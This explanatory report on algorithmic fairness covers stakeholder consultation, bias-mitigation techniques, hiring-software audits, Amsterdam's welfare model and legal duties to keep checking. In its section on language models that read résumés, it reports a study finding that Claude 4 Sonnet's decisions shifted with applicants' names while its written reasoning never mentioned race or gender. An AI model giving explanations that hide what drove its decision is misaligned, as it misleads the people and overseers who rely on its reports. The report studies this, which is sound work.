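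How people bargain depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the organisation may go ahead anyway, it has little reason to compromise. If it may not, every participant has a veto, which favours whoever is content with the present arrangements, even though these may be worse than any of the proposals. Suppose caseworkers currently admit 10% of group B. A representative of group A who prefers this could keep disagreeing and so block every option that would admit more people from B. The city could avoid this by letting elected councillors decide after a fixed period, with the objections on record. The decision's authority would then come from the councillors, not from unanimous consent.

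An agreement can also be unjust. Suppose the representatives of A and B share the places between their groups and exclude recent immigrants, whom nobody invited. Everyone at the meeting is satisfied, the city meets its published objectives, and the satisfaction survey results are excellent. Under Habermas's principle, this agreement is unjust because the immigrants are affected and could reasonably refuse it. Curto and Comim would also condemn it, since they require all affected groups to take part, but their measures of success would reveal the exclusion only if somebody had already noticed it. Future applicants are even harder to include because nobody yet knows who they are.

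Agreement therefore doesn't make an outcome just, and Curto and Comim's minimum standard implies that they accept this. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a decision is more likely to be just if people who live with the system have examined it, because they know things its developers don't, such as why trainees drop out. Reasonable people disagree about some trade-offs, and those who live with the system also have a better claim to settle them than an engineer who happens to set the threshold. Both advantages shrink when the discussion leaves out some affected people or participants are afraid to speak.

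### A method without a trial

Nobody knows whether the SAF process delivers these advantages. Curto and Comim wrote in 2023 that nobody had validated it empirically, and called for case studies and a review by a multidisciplinary ethics board. Nobody appears to have published a trial since. Ramon Llull University's record of their article lists only three Scopus citations.

Researchers have tried out related methods. *I think this is fair* (2025) had 30 people without AI expertise choose whom to protect, which metrics to apply and how much unfairness to accept. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) presents a method for finding fairness problems across a whole organisational process. After a presentation and a worked example, focus groups generally found the method structured and understandable. Neither study tested the SAF process, and a method that people find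 clear may not change the resulting system.

A useful trial would follow a project from stage 0 through at least one revision and compare it with a similar project that used ordinary consultation. Researchers could record whether stakeholders changed the label, the threshold or the decision to build, and whether wrongful disparities fell. Curto and Comim hold that participation is a goal in itself as well as a means, so on their view a finding of no reduction in bias would not refute the case for involving people. It would, however, remove one of the main reasons for a city to pay for nine stages of participation.

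## How much bias can mitigation remove, and at what cost?

The SAF process is untested, but researchers have tested hundreds of technical methods for reducing bias. If these methods can make disparities negligible with few drawbacks, the impossibility theorems matter less in practice than in theory.

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications and sorts their methods by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes a trained model's decisions. In-processing is the most popular, with 212 publications, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing. Seventy publications combine more than one kind.

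### Reweighting and penalties

A well-known pre-processing method, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, gives some training records more influence than others:

1. Count the records for each combination of group and outcome.
2. Work out how many there would be if group and outcome were unrelated.
3. Give each record a weight equal to the expected number divided by the actual number.
4. Train the model as usual, but multiply each record's error by its weight.

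Suppose the city's past records have the same make-up as its 2,000 applicants. Overall, 35% complete the scheme, so if group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 350 completers and 650 non-completers.

| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, completed | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
| Group A, dropped out | 500 | 650 | 1.30 |
| Group B, completed | 200 | 350 | 1.75 |
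| Group B, dropped out | 800 | 650 | 0.81 |

With these weights, both groups appear to have a base rate of 35%, so the model is less likely to use membership of group B to predict dropping out. This tends to narrow the gap in selection rates, but the size of the gap still depends on the threshold the team chooses. The weights also leave every label unchanged, including the wrong ones.

An in-processing method can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

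average loss + λ × gap between the groups.

The developer chooses the number λ (lambda). The three candidate models that illustrated the worst-group rule also show the effect of λ. In that example, the gap was the difference between error rates for disabled and non-disabled applicants.

| | Average loss | Gap | Total if λ = 0.05 | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 13% | 30 points | 14.5% | 28% | 73% |
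| Model 2 | 14.6% | 6 points | 14.9% | 17.6% | 26.6% |
| Model 3 | 22% | 0 points | 22% | 22% | 22% |

A small penalty selects Model 1 and a moderate one selects Model 2. A heavy penalty selects Model 3, even though Model 2 is better for both groups. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues proposed a variant in which a second program predicts each person's group from the model's outputs, and training penalizes the model whenever the prediction is correct.

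Both kinds of method require access to the training process. A city that buys its model from a supplier may see only the scores, in which case it can use only post-processing.

### Separate thresholds and a coin toss

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to equalise the error rates of any trained model by changing only its thresholds:

1. For each group, compute the true and false positive rates at every threshold.
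2. Find the pairs of rates that both groups can reach. If a pair lies between two of a group's thresholds, the developer can reach it by choosing between those thresholds at random.
3. From these pairs, pick the one whose mistakes cost least.

Suppose the city's model sorts applicants into three bands.

| Band | A: completers | A: non-completers | B: completers | B: non-completers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
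| High | 400 | 100 | 140 | 80 |
| Middle | 75 | 150 | 40 | 160 |
| Low | 25 | 250 | 20 | 560 |

If the city admits only the high band, the true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in group A but 70% and 10% in group B. Admitting B's middle band as well would raise B's rates to 90% and 30%. To match A's rates, the city tosses a coin for each person in B's middle band. On average, it then admits 160 completers and 160 non-completers from B in total. If a wasted place and a wrongful refusal are equally bad, no other way of equalizing the rates does less total harm.

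Because of the coin toss, two people from B with identical forms may get different decisions. Hardt and colleagues show that developers can avoid the coin toss by requiring only equal true positive rates, a weaker criterion they call equal opportunity. If the scores were finely graded, the city could lower B's threshold until it admitted 80% of B's completers.

Equalising both true and false positive rates can also make a good model worse. The city's predictive-parity model already satisfies equal opportunity, but its false positive rate is 20% in A and only 5% in B. To raise B's rate to 20% without changing its true positive rate, the city would have to refuse a random 4% of the people from B whom the model selects and admit a random 16% of those it rejects. This would add 120 places but no completers. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive for the decision-maker to collect better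 information about the group that is hardest to predict, because that group limits the result.

They also prove that such methods cannot reveal why a gap exists. In one of their scenarios, the most accurate score relies on group membership or a stand-in for it, such as an ancestor's profession. In the other, it relies only on wealth, which affects whether people repay loans and differs between groups. The two scenarios produce identical statistics for groups, outcomes and scores, so no test based on these alone can distinguish them, and a developer can close a gap without learning what caused it.

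### Nearly satisfying several criteria

The theorems rule out exact equality on several criteria, but few developers need equality to be exact. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, made the first systematic case for accepting small differences. They began with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. Suppose two groups may differ by up to m on each of these, and their base rates differ by d. The share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the three conditions is

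4m/d − 4m²/d²,

provided that d is at least 2m. The base rates in the training scheme are 30 points apart, so a margin of two points would allow 25% of all pairs and a margin of five points 56%.

These shares are less encouraging than they look, because the formula counts every arithmetically possible combination of rates, and most of them may be useless or unattainable by any model trained on the available data. If the base rates were only ten points apart, a five-point margin would allow every combination, including those of models that guess at random.

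Bell and colleagues then replaced accuracy with positive predictive value, which matters more when places are scarce. They used a computer to count the possible combinations in steps of one percentage point, and found 3,640 with no margin and 199,314 with a margin of ten points. With a five-point margin, many combinations remained when the base rates were less than 20 points apart. There were more when base rates were near 50% and when predictive values were high.

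The researchers used real records of Ukrainian school-leavers, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and US census respondents, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people. They required each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. A program searched for a list of people that met all three conditions without lowering the overall predictive value, which they had capped at 70%. It found such a list in 29 of the 32 cases, and in 15 of them it could do so for lists of any length. It also found one for all five census outcomes even when respondents were grouped by race and sex together.

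However, the program was given everybody's outcome before it chose the lists. The experiment therefore shows that fair selections exist, but not that a model could find them from features such as age and schooling. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such models.

Neither of the city's models would pass their test, but a more accurate one could. Suppose it admitted 400 completers and 45 non-completers from A, and 160 completers and 60 non-completers from B.

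| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 9% | 7.5% | 0.83 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 73% | 0.81 |
| Share of those admitted who drop out | 10% | 27% | 2.7 |

All three ratios in the test are within the limits, but the people admitted from B are almost three times as likely to drop out. The gap looks small as a ratio of success rates but large as a ratio of failure rates.

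### Equal access to scarce help

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani tested actual predictions from four systems in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020; journal version 2021). They had built three of the systems with public agencies and based the fourth on public data from a charity.

| Place or organisation | What the model selects | Groups compared |
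|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of jail, for mental health support | Racial and ethnic groups |
| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings and similar housing for safety inspections | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador | 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out | Pupils who are old for their school year, and others |
| DonorsChoose, a US charity | 1,000 classroom projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer schools and others |

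The researchers wanted each programme to reach the same share of people in need in every group (equal true positive rates). Without adjustment, the rate was 50% higher for white people than for others in Kansas, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%. They used older records to choose a threshold for each group, kept the total number of places fixed, and checked the results on later records. Disparities fell substantially, and the predictive value of the selected list changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

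Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the adjustment lowers predictive value so little because the lists are short. People just below the cutoff for a short list need help almost as often as people just above it. For example, an agency with 500 places might drop 20 people who each have a 50% chance of needing help and add 20 from another group who each have a 48% chance. It should expect to lose less than half of one correct selection, or under 0.1 percentage points of predictive value.

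A more elaborate method, which picked the best model for each group separately, did not improve results. It worked less well for Hispanic people in Kansas, who made up only about 11% of the records, probably because a model can do well on a small group by luck and then perform worse on new cases.

These findings are compatible with the theorems because the researchers equalised only one rate and did not require predictive values or false positive rates to match across groups. The researchers expect a larger trade-off where a programme offers more places, or where the available features are much less predictive for some groups. Their evidence is strongest for programmes that can help only a few people.

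### Where post-processing did harm

Results since then have been more mixed. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the Fairlearn toolkit's ThresholdOptimizer to data from eight domains. This tool sets partly random thresholds for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law-school records, so the data came from seven independent sources.

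When Narla set the tool to equalize selection rates, the outcome depended largely on how unequal the rates were at first. The gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened in 3 of the 4 where it had been less than 5. The table gives some of the results.

| Data and type of model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
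| Law school, gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |
| US census income, gradient boosting (groups of 30 or more) | 30.2 points | 7.8 points | 3.5 points at most |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting (groups of 30 or more) | 36.1 points | 20.0 points | None |
| Farm business loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | Not measured |

Some of the apparent failures came from measuring tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so changing a single prediction could move the Native American selection rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 highly unequal cases. The remaining case improved once Narla chose the thresholds using records the model had not trained on. A team should make both checks, but leaving a group out of the measurement doesn't show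 that the model treats its members fairly.

A ratio can also improve while outcomes for the disadvantaged group get worse. Before the adjustment, one model of Lending Club loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4%. The actual default rate was 20%. A lender that relied on the new predictions could report parity while refusing far more poor borrowers than before.

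The accuracy losses Narla found don't necessarily contradict Rodolfa and colleagues' results, because the two studies changed different things. Rodolfa and colleagues kept the number of selections fixed, while Narla's tool could change it. The tool also optimized for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to getting each of the two outcomes right, whereas the original models used a default threshold. Part of the 15.9-point loss therefore comes from the new objective rather than the fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges this but did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

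### When the test shares the bias

All these studies measured fairness against recorded outcomes, so they could miss measurement bias in the labels. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of an employer that trains a hiring model on performance reviews and then tests its fairness on other reviews from the same data.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) measured how much bias such a test can miss. They used data from an audit study, a field experiment in which researchers send out invented applications. For that study, economists had answered 13,371 US job advertisements with 40,208 résumés that were comparable except for the applicant's age. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Since age was the only systematic difference, the gap is a good measure of discrimination.

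Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers and to call back the 16% of applicants with the highest scores. They then tried a common remedy, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data at random until both age groups had the same callback rate. To test the result, they needed labels without the employers' bias, which they estimated as follows:

1. They trained a model to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age.
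2. For each résumé, they compared the predictions for a younger and an older applicant.
3. Where age seemed to matter most, they removed a younger applicant's callback and gave one to an older applicant.
4. They repeated this until the callback rates were equal.

On the employers' own labels, a random forest trained on the resampled data appeared to favour older applicants slightly, with a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher for them. On the repaired labels, the rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. For a neural network, the gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points, which is the "≈ 10%" disparity in the paper's abstract. Resampling had equalised the callback rates in the training data, but the data still reflected the employers' habit of passing over well-qualified older people.

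The illusion grew when the researchers made the data more like ordinary hiring records, in which the groups differ in relevant skills. In the most extreme version, 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers valued. The neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points when measured against the employers' labels, but favoured younger ones by 27 points when measured against the repaired labels.

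Training the random forest on repaired labels reduced its gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points but lowered its AUC by about one point. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, with 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect model. The models scored only about 58% or 59% to begin with, so they were poor at predicting callbacks. The final test may also overstate the benefit of the repair, because the same procedure produced both the training labels and the test labels. Sariola and colleagues note that they still did not directly know which applicants deserved a callback.

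An employer could not easily copy this method with its own records, because real applicants of different ages also differ in experience and skill. It could instead run an audit study of its own recruiters or look for an independent measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared medical costs with illness.

### Language models that read résumés

Large language models can assess a résumé without training on an employer's past decisions. The simplest way to reduce their bias is to instruct them not to discriminate, and earlier studies found that this worked well. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still works when the prompt resembles a real hiring task.

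Karvonen and Marks gave commercial and open models real résumés under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, differences in interview rates were close to zero. They then added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% appeared, always favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

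The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed depending on the name, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The more successful mitigation changed the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks found the direction u in which these lists differed most clearly on average between, for example, Black and white applicants. They then replaced v with

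v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 1 and 3, every résumé would now have the value 2. In the four open models they edited, this cut the gaps to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. It also reduced a gap that appeared when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The cost on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An employer that reaches a commercial model only through its supplier's interface can't make this change itself.

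The impossibility theorems do not apply here because the compared applicants have identical qualifications, so the groups have equal base rates. For the same reason, a 1% gap in this test would not show that a model's error rates are equal among real applicants, whose schooling and careers differ.

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) measured accuracy instead. GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and its AUC differed between men and women by about 2 to 4.5 points. Accuracy matters because a tool that can't recognise a good candidate may treat all groups alike simply because it chooses badly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality".

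A hiring test measures a definite decision, but the same language model may also draft letters, summarise reports and give medical advice. These tasks share no single outcome, label or base rate, so a developer cannot compute one true positive rate for the whole model and compare it across groups. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that one figure would not be enough even for hiring, because the gap between groups changed with the company in the prompt.

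### Who decides what is small enough

The studies used different standards for a small disparity, and mostly the researchers chose them.

| Study | Standard | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | Rates within five points in the main analysis; ratios of 0.8 to 1.2 in the experiments | The researchers |
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Equal true positive rates as the aim, with no stated margin | The researchers; agencies' priorities shaped the labels and the choice of groups |
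| Narla | Selection rates within ten points; a ratio of at least 0.8 | Research convention; the ratio comes from US employment guidelines |
| Sariola and colleagues | Zero means no discrimination, with no stated margin | The researchers |
| Karvonen and Marks | No margin set in advance; they call gaps below 2.5% "very low" | The researchers |

Whether a model passes a fairness test can depend on whether the test uses the difference between groups' rates or their ratio. Before its adjustment, the Lending Club model's predicted default rates differed by 2.4 percentage points between income groups, well within the ten-point convention, but it flagged the poorest borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest. Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments because a fixed margin is very lenient when rates are low.

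The number of people affected also matters. If an employer screened 100,000 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, a gap of 2.5 points would mean 2,500 more interviews for one group than for the other. Bell and colleagues recommend that developers consult stakeholders and experts and set the margin before they look for a model.

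## Does fairness shown in development last in use?

A team that sets a margin and meets it before release has shown only how its model treats the people in its test data. Later applicants may differ, staff may change the threshold, and feedback loops may distort the records used to train the next version. In the invented agreement on the training scheme, even a successful childcare programme broke predictive parity. Outsiders rarely see results from systems in use, but researchers and journalists have recently examined two whose developers had made a serious effort to be fair. One screened job applicants for large companies, and the other screened welfare applications in Amsterdam.

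### A vendor that tested its models

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of pymetrics, which sold screening software to employers. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications through pymetrics for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers treat the other 41.8% as rejected because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read.

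The company pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release. In a study it funded, external researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own study of selection rates found nothing that would prompt an investigation under US law.

### The four-fifths test

Under US employment guidelines from 1978, a hiring procedure has an adverse impact if a group's impact ratio (its selection rate divided by the most selected group's) is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to blame on chance. For the second condition, Bommasani and colleagues require z to be at least 1.96, where

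z = gap in selection rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

p is the selection rate of the two groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants.

Suppose software recommends 100 of 200 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for a finance job. The impact ratio is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6 and z is about 3.3, so the job shows adverse impact. With a tenth as many applicants and the same percentages, z would be about 1.0, and the job would pass. A small employer could therefore keep a large disparity for years before it had enough applicants for the disparity to be statistically significant.

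Adverse impact is a reason to investigate and can be evidence in court, but it does not by itself make a practice illegal. An employer may be able to justify the practice, and the dispute may then be about whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served the business equally well.

### How pooling hid the disparity

Now add a warehouse job that recommends 80% of applicants from both groups.

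| | Black applicants | White applicants | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 160 of 200 = 80% | 80 of 100 = 80% | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 = 30% | 100 of 200 = 50% | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 190 of 300 = 63% | 180 of 300 = 60% | 1.06 |

In the pooled figures, Black applicants seem to do slightly better than white applicants because most Black applicants applied for the job that accepts nearly everyone. Pooling can also hide two gaps that run in opposite directions. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance.

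The pymetrics records show the same effect. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people, and every group's impact ratio was well above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately because US guidelines apply to particular jobs.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
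| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.

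Testing hundreds of positions will produce some apparent failures by chance, so the figures above include a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. Grouping positions by occupation again hid nearly all of the problem. Only architecture and engineering jobs fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

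These results show that careful checks before release did not prevent adverse impact in use. The researchers did not follow any model from its release test to its live results, so the results don't show that fair models became unfair. Some models may have met pymetrics's standard on its reference data and failed it among the people who applied. Others may have had problems that the checks missed. The researchers couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't say which explanation is right.

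Adverse impact may be greater than the study measured, because only 40% of applicants gave their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 had done so. But the study covers only one vendor, whose games differ greatly from software that reads résumés, and its records end in 2022. It also covers only the software's recommendations, so it doesn't show how often recruiters overruled them or whom they finally hired.

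### Rejected by every employer

Using the same vendor also links employers' decisions. The software rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. In a more exact comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found that, for every number of applications, repeated rejection was more common than chance would produce.

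Forty-two models served more than one company. More often, different models gave similar weights to the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days. If an applicant played badly in January, those results counted in every application until December.

Applying elsewhere would have helped. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply to only a handful of jobs, usually of similar kinds. When the researchers simulated more realistic choices, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

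The fairness of this repeated rejection is harder to judge than adverse impact, because the researchers had no measure of ability. They cannot tell whether the people the software always rejected would have done the jobs well. They compare the pymetrics records with an earlier study, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and rejection by every firm was no more common than chance predicts. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for every firm to turn down.

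*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether applicants rejected by one firm will be rejected by every firm that uses the same algorithm. If each firm hires the top-ranked person still available, the runner-up at the first firm may get the job at the next. This argument works for software that ranks people, but not where applicants face a fixed threshold, as they did at pymetrics, because a score of 0.4 stays below 0.5 however many rivals find work. The paper also considers the worry that one algorithm is much more likely to be biased against a group than 90 separate algorithms are to all be biased against it.

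### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. It gave journalists its code and documents and ran tests for them on data it could not legally release. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the results.

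The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but none directly recorded sex, nationality or ethnicity. The developers also had to choose a fairness criterion, which mattered because three measures of wrongful flagging gave conflicting results for the city's original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
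|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of each whole group, so that members of every group would be equally likely to be investigated needlessly. It rejected the measure in the last row, on which Dutch applicants did worse, because it thought that measure was about the efficiency of predictions.

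The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, which first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the council's comments led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. The council nevertheless wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop the experiment, which it called "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Under the SAF process, the council's objection could have ended the project before anyone built a model.

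Before using the model on live cases, the developers ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. The developers then reweighted the training data, much as Kamiran and Calders had proposed, to weaken the link between a non-Western nationality and deserving investigation. This almost closed the gap, but the difference in how often a flag was wrong grew, as did the difference between full-time parents and everyone else.

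The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, older applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, older applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

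In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better than they were at finding the people who should be flagged.

Lighthouse Reports traces the extra flags to a threshold that was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose a model flags 70% of the cases that need investigation and 30% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 cases need it, the model flags 500 cases, 150 of them wrongly. If only 70 need it, the model flags 328 cases, 279 of them wrongly. The city could have raised the threshold to correct this.

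The reversal between groups is harder to explain. The reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost equally on the older applications, so the weights alone can't explain it. The applicants may have changed, and investigators may have judged live cases differently. Part of the reversal may also be chance, because there were so few applications.

The city's own account is more favourable. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the pilot "yielded positive results based on the chosen evaluation metrics" and says it ended because of concerns on the city council, which matched those of the Participation Council. The journalists' account is more convincing on bias because it gives results by group, although it relies on figures that the city calculated and could not fully reproduce. The pilot's manager, who wanted another 12 months of testing, also told the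 journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said that he could not have justified continuing with a biased algorithm.

After spending roughly €500,000, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists the model as out of use. But it still includes the finding from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry does not mention that live results contradicted this finding.

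### Legal duties to keep checking

Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. If so, the law has to require checks on a system's results in use as well as tests before release.

The European Union's AI Act requires checks during both development and use for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. Article 9 requires them to review risks regularly throughout a system's life, and Article 72 requires them to keep collecting and analysing data on its performance. Organisations that use a system must also monitor it. The Act does not set a maximum disparity,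 so providers still have to decide which disparities are acceptable.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That should make it easier to compare groups in live results. Pymetrics's clients often could not do this because most applicants had not given their race.

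New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios but has no pass mark. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and that the guidance's worked example appears to merge the data. In an audit of merged data, pymetrics's pooled ratios of 0.90 and 0.91 would have looked unremarkable. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that many employers avoid the law by deciding for themselves that it doesn't cover them. Even a proper audit would not answer Narayanan's objection that a tool can treat groups alike without predicting who can do the job.

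In California, Civil Rights Council regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep related records for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but evidence of testing counts in a discrimination case, as does how good, broad and recent the testing was. An employer that relied on one test from years earlier would have a weaker defence.

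| Law | What it requires | How often |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Examination of data for bias, then risk management and monitoring | Before release and throughout the system's life |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent audit and published results | Every year of use |
| California's employment regulations | No discrimination; testing is optional but counts as evidence | No schedule, but recent tests count for more |
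| US federal guidelines of 1978 | Selection rates compared for each job | At least yearly for larger employers |

None of these laws allows a single test before release to cover a system's whole life. New York's comes closest, because it lets an employer rely on each audit for a year. New disparities can appear sooner than that, as they did within a few months in Amsterdam's model.

A 2025 executive order from President Trump directs scrutiny of disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the federal four-fifths test. Bommasani and colleagues say the order's effect on employment law is unclear.

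Much of the enforcement in the United States therefore depends on people who sue. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

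That ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether Workday's software discriminated. To decide that, the court would need the kind of evidence that pymetrics voluntarily gave researchers. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from giving researchers similar access, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring it. Lawsuits are a slow substitute, since three years after Mobley sued, Workday was still arguing that California's civil rights laws did not apply to it, which the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

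## Do stakeholder agreements and lifecycle procedures change what is built?

Lawsuits and audits mostly catch unfair systems after they have harmed someone. Procedures such as the SAF process and the Turing Institute's workbook could prevent some of that harm, but only if people without technical training can choose between fairness criteria and developers act on those choices. Researchers have studied both conditions, mostly with small groups, and have seldom measured the finished systems.

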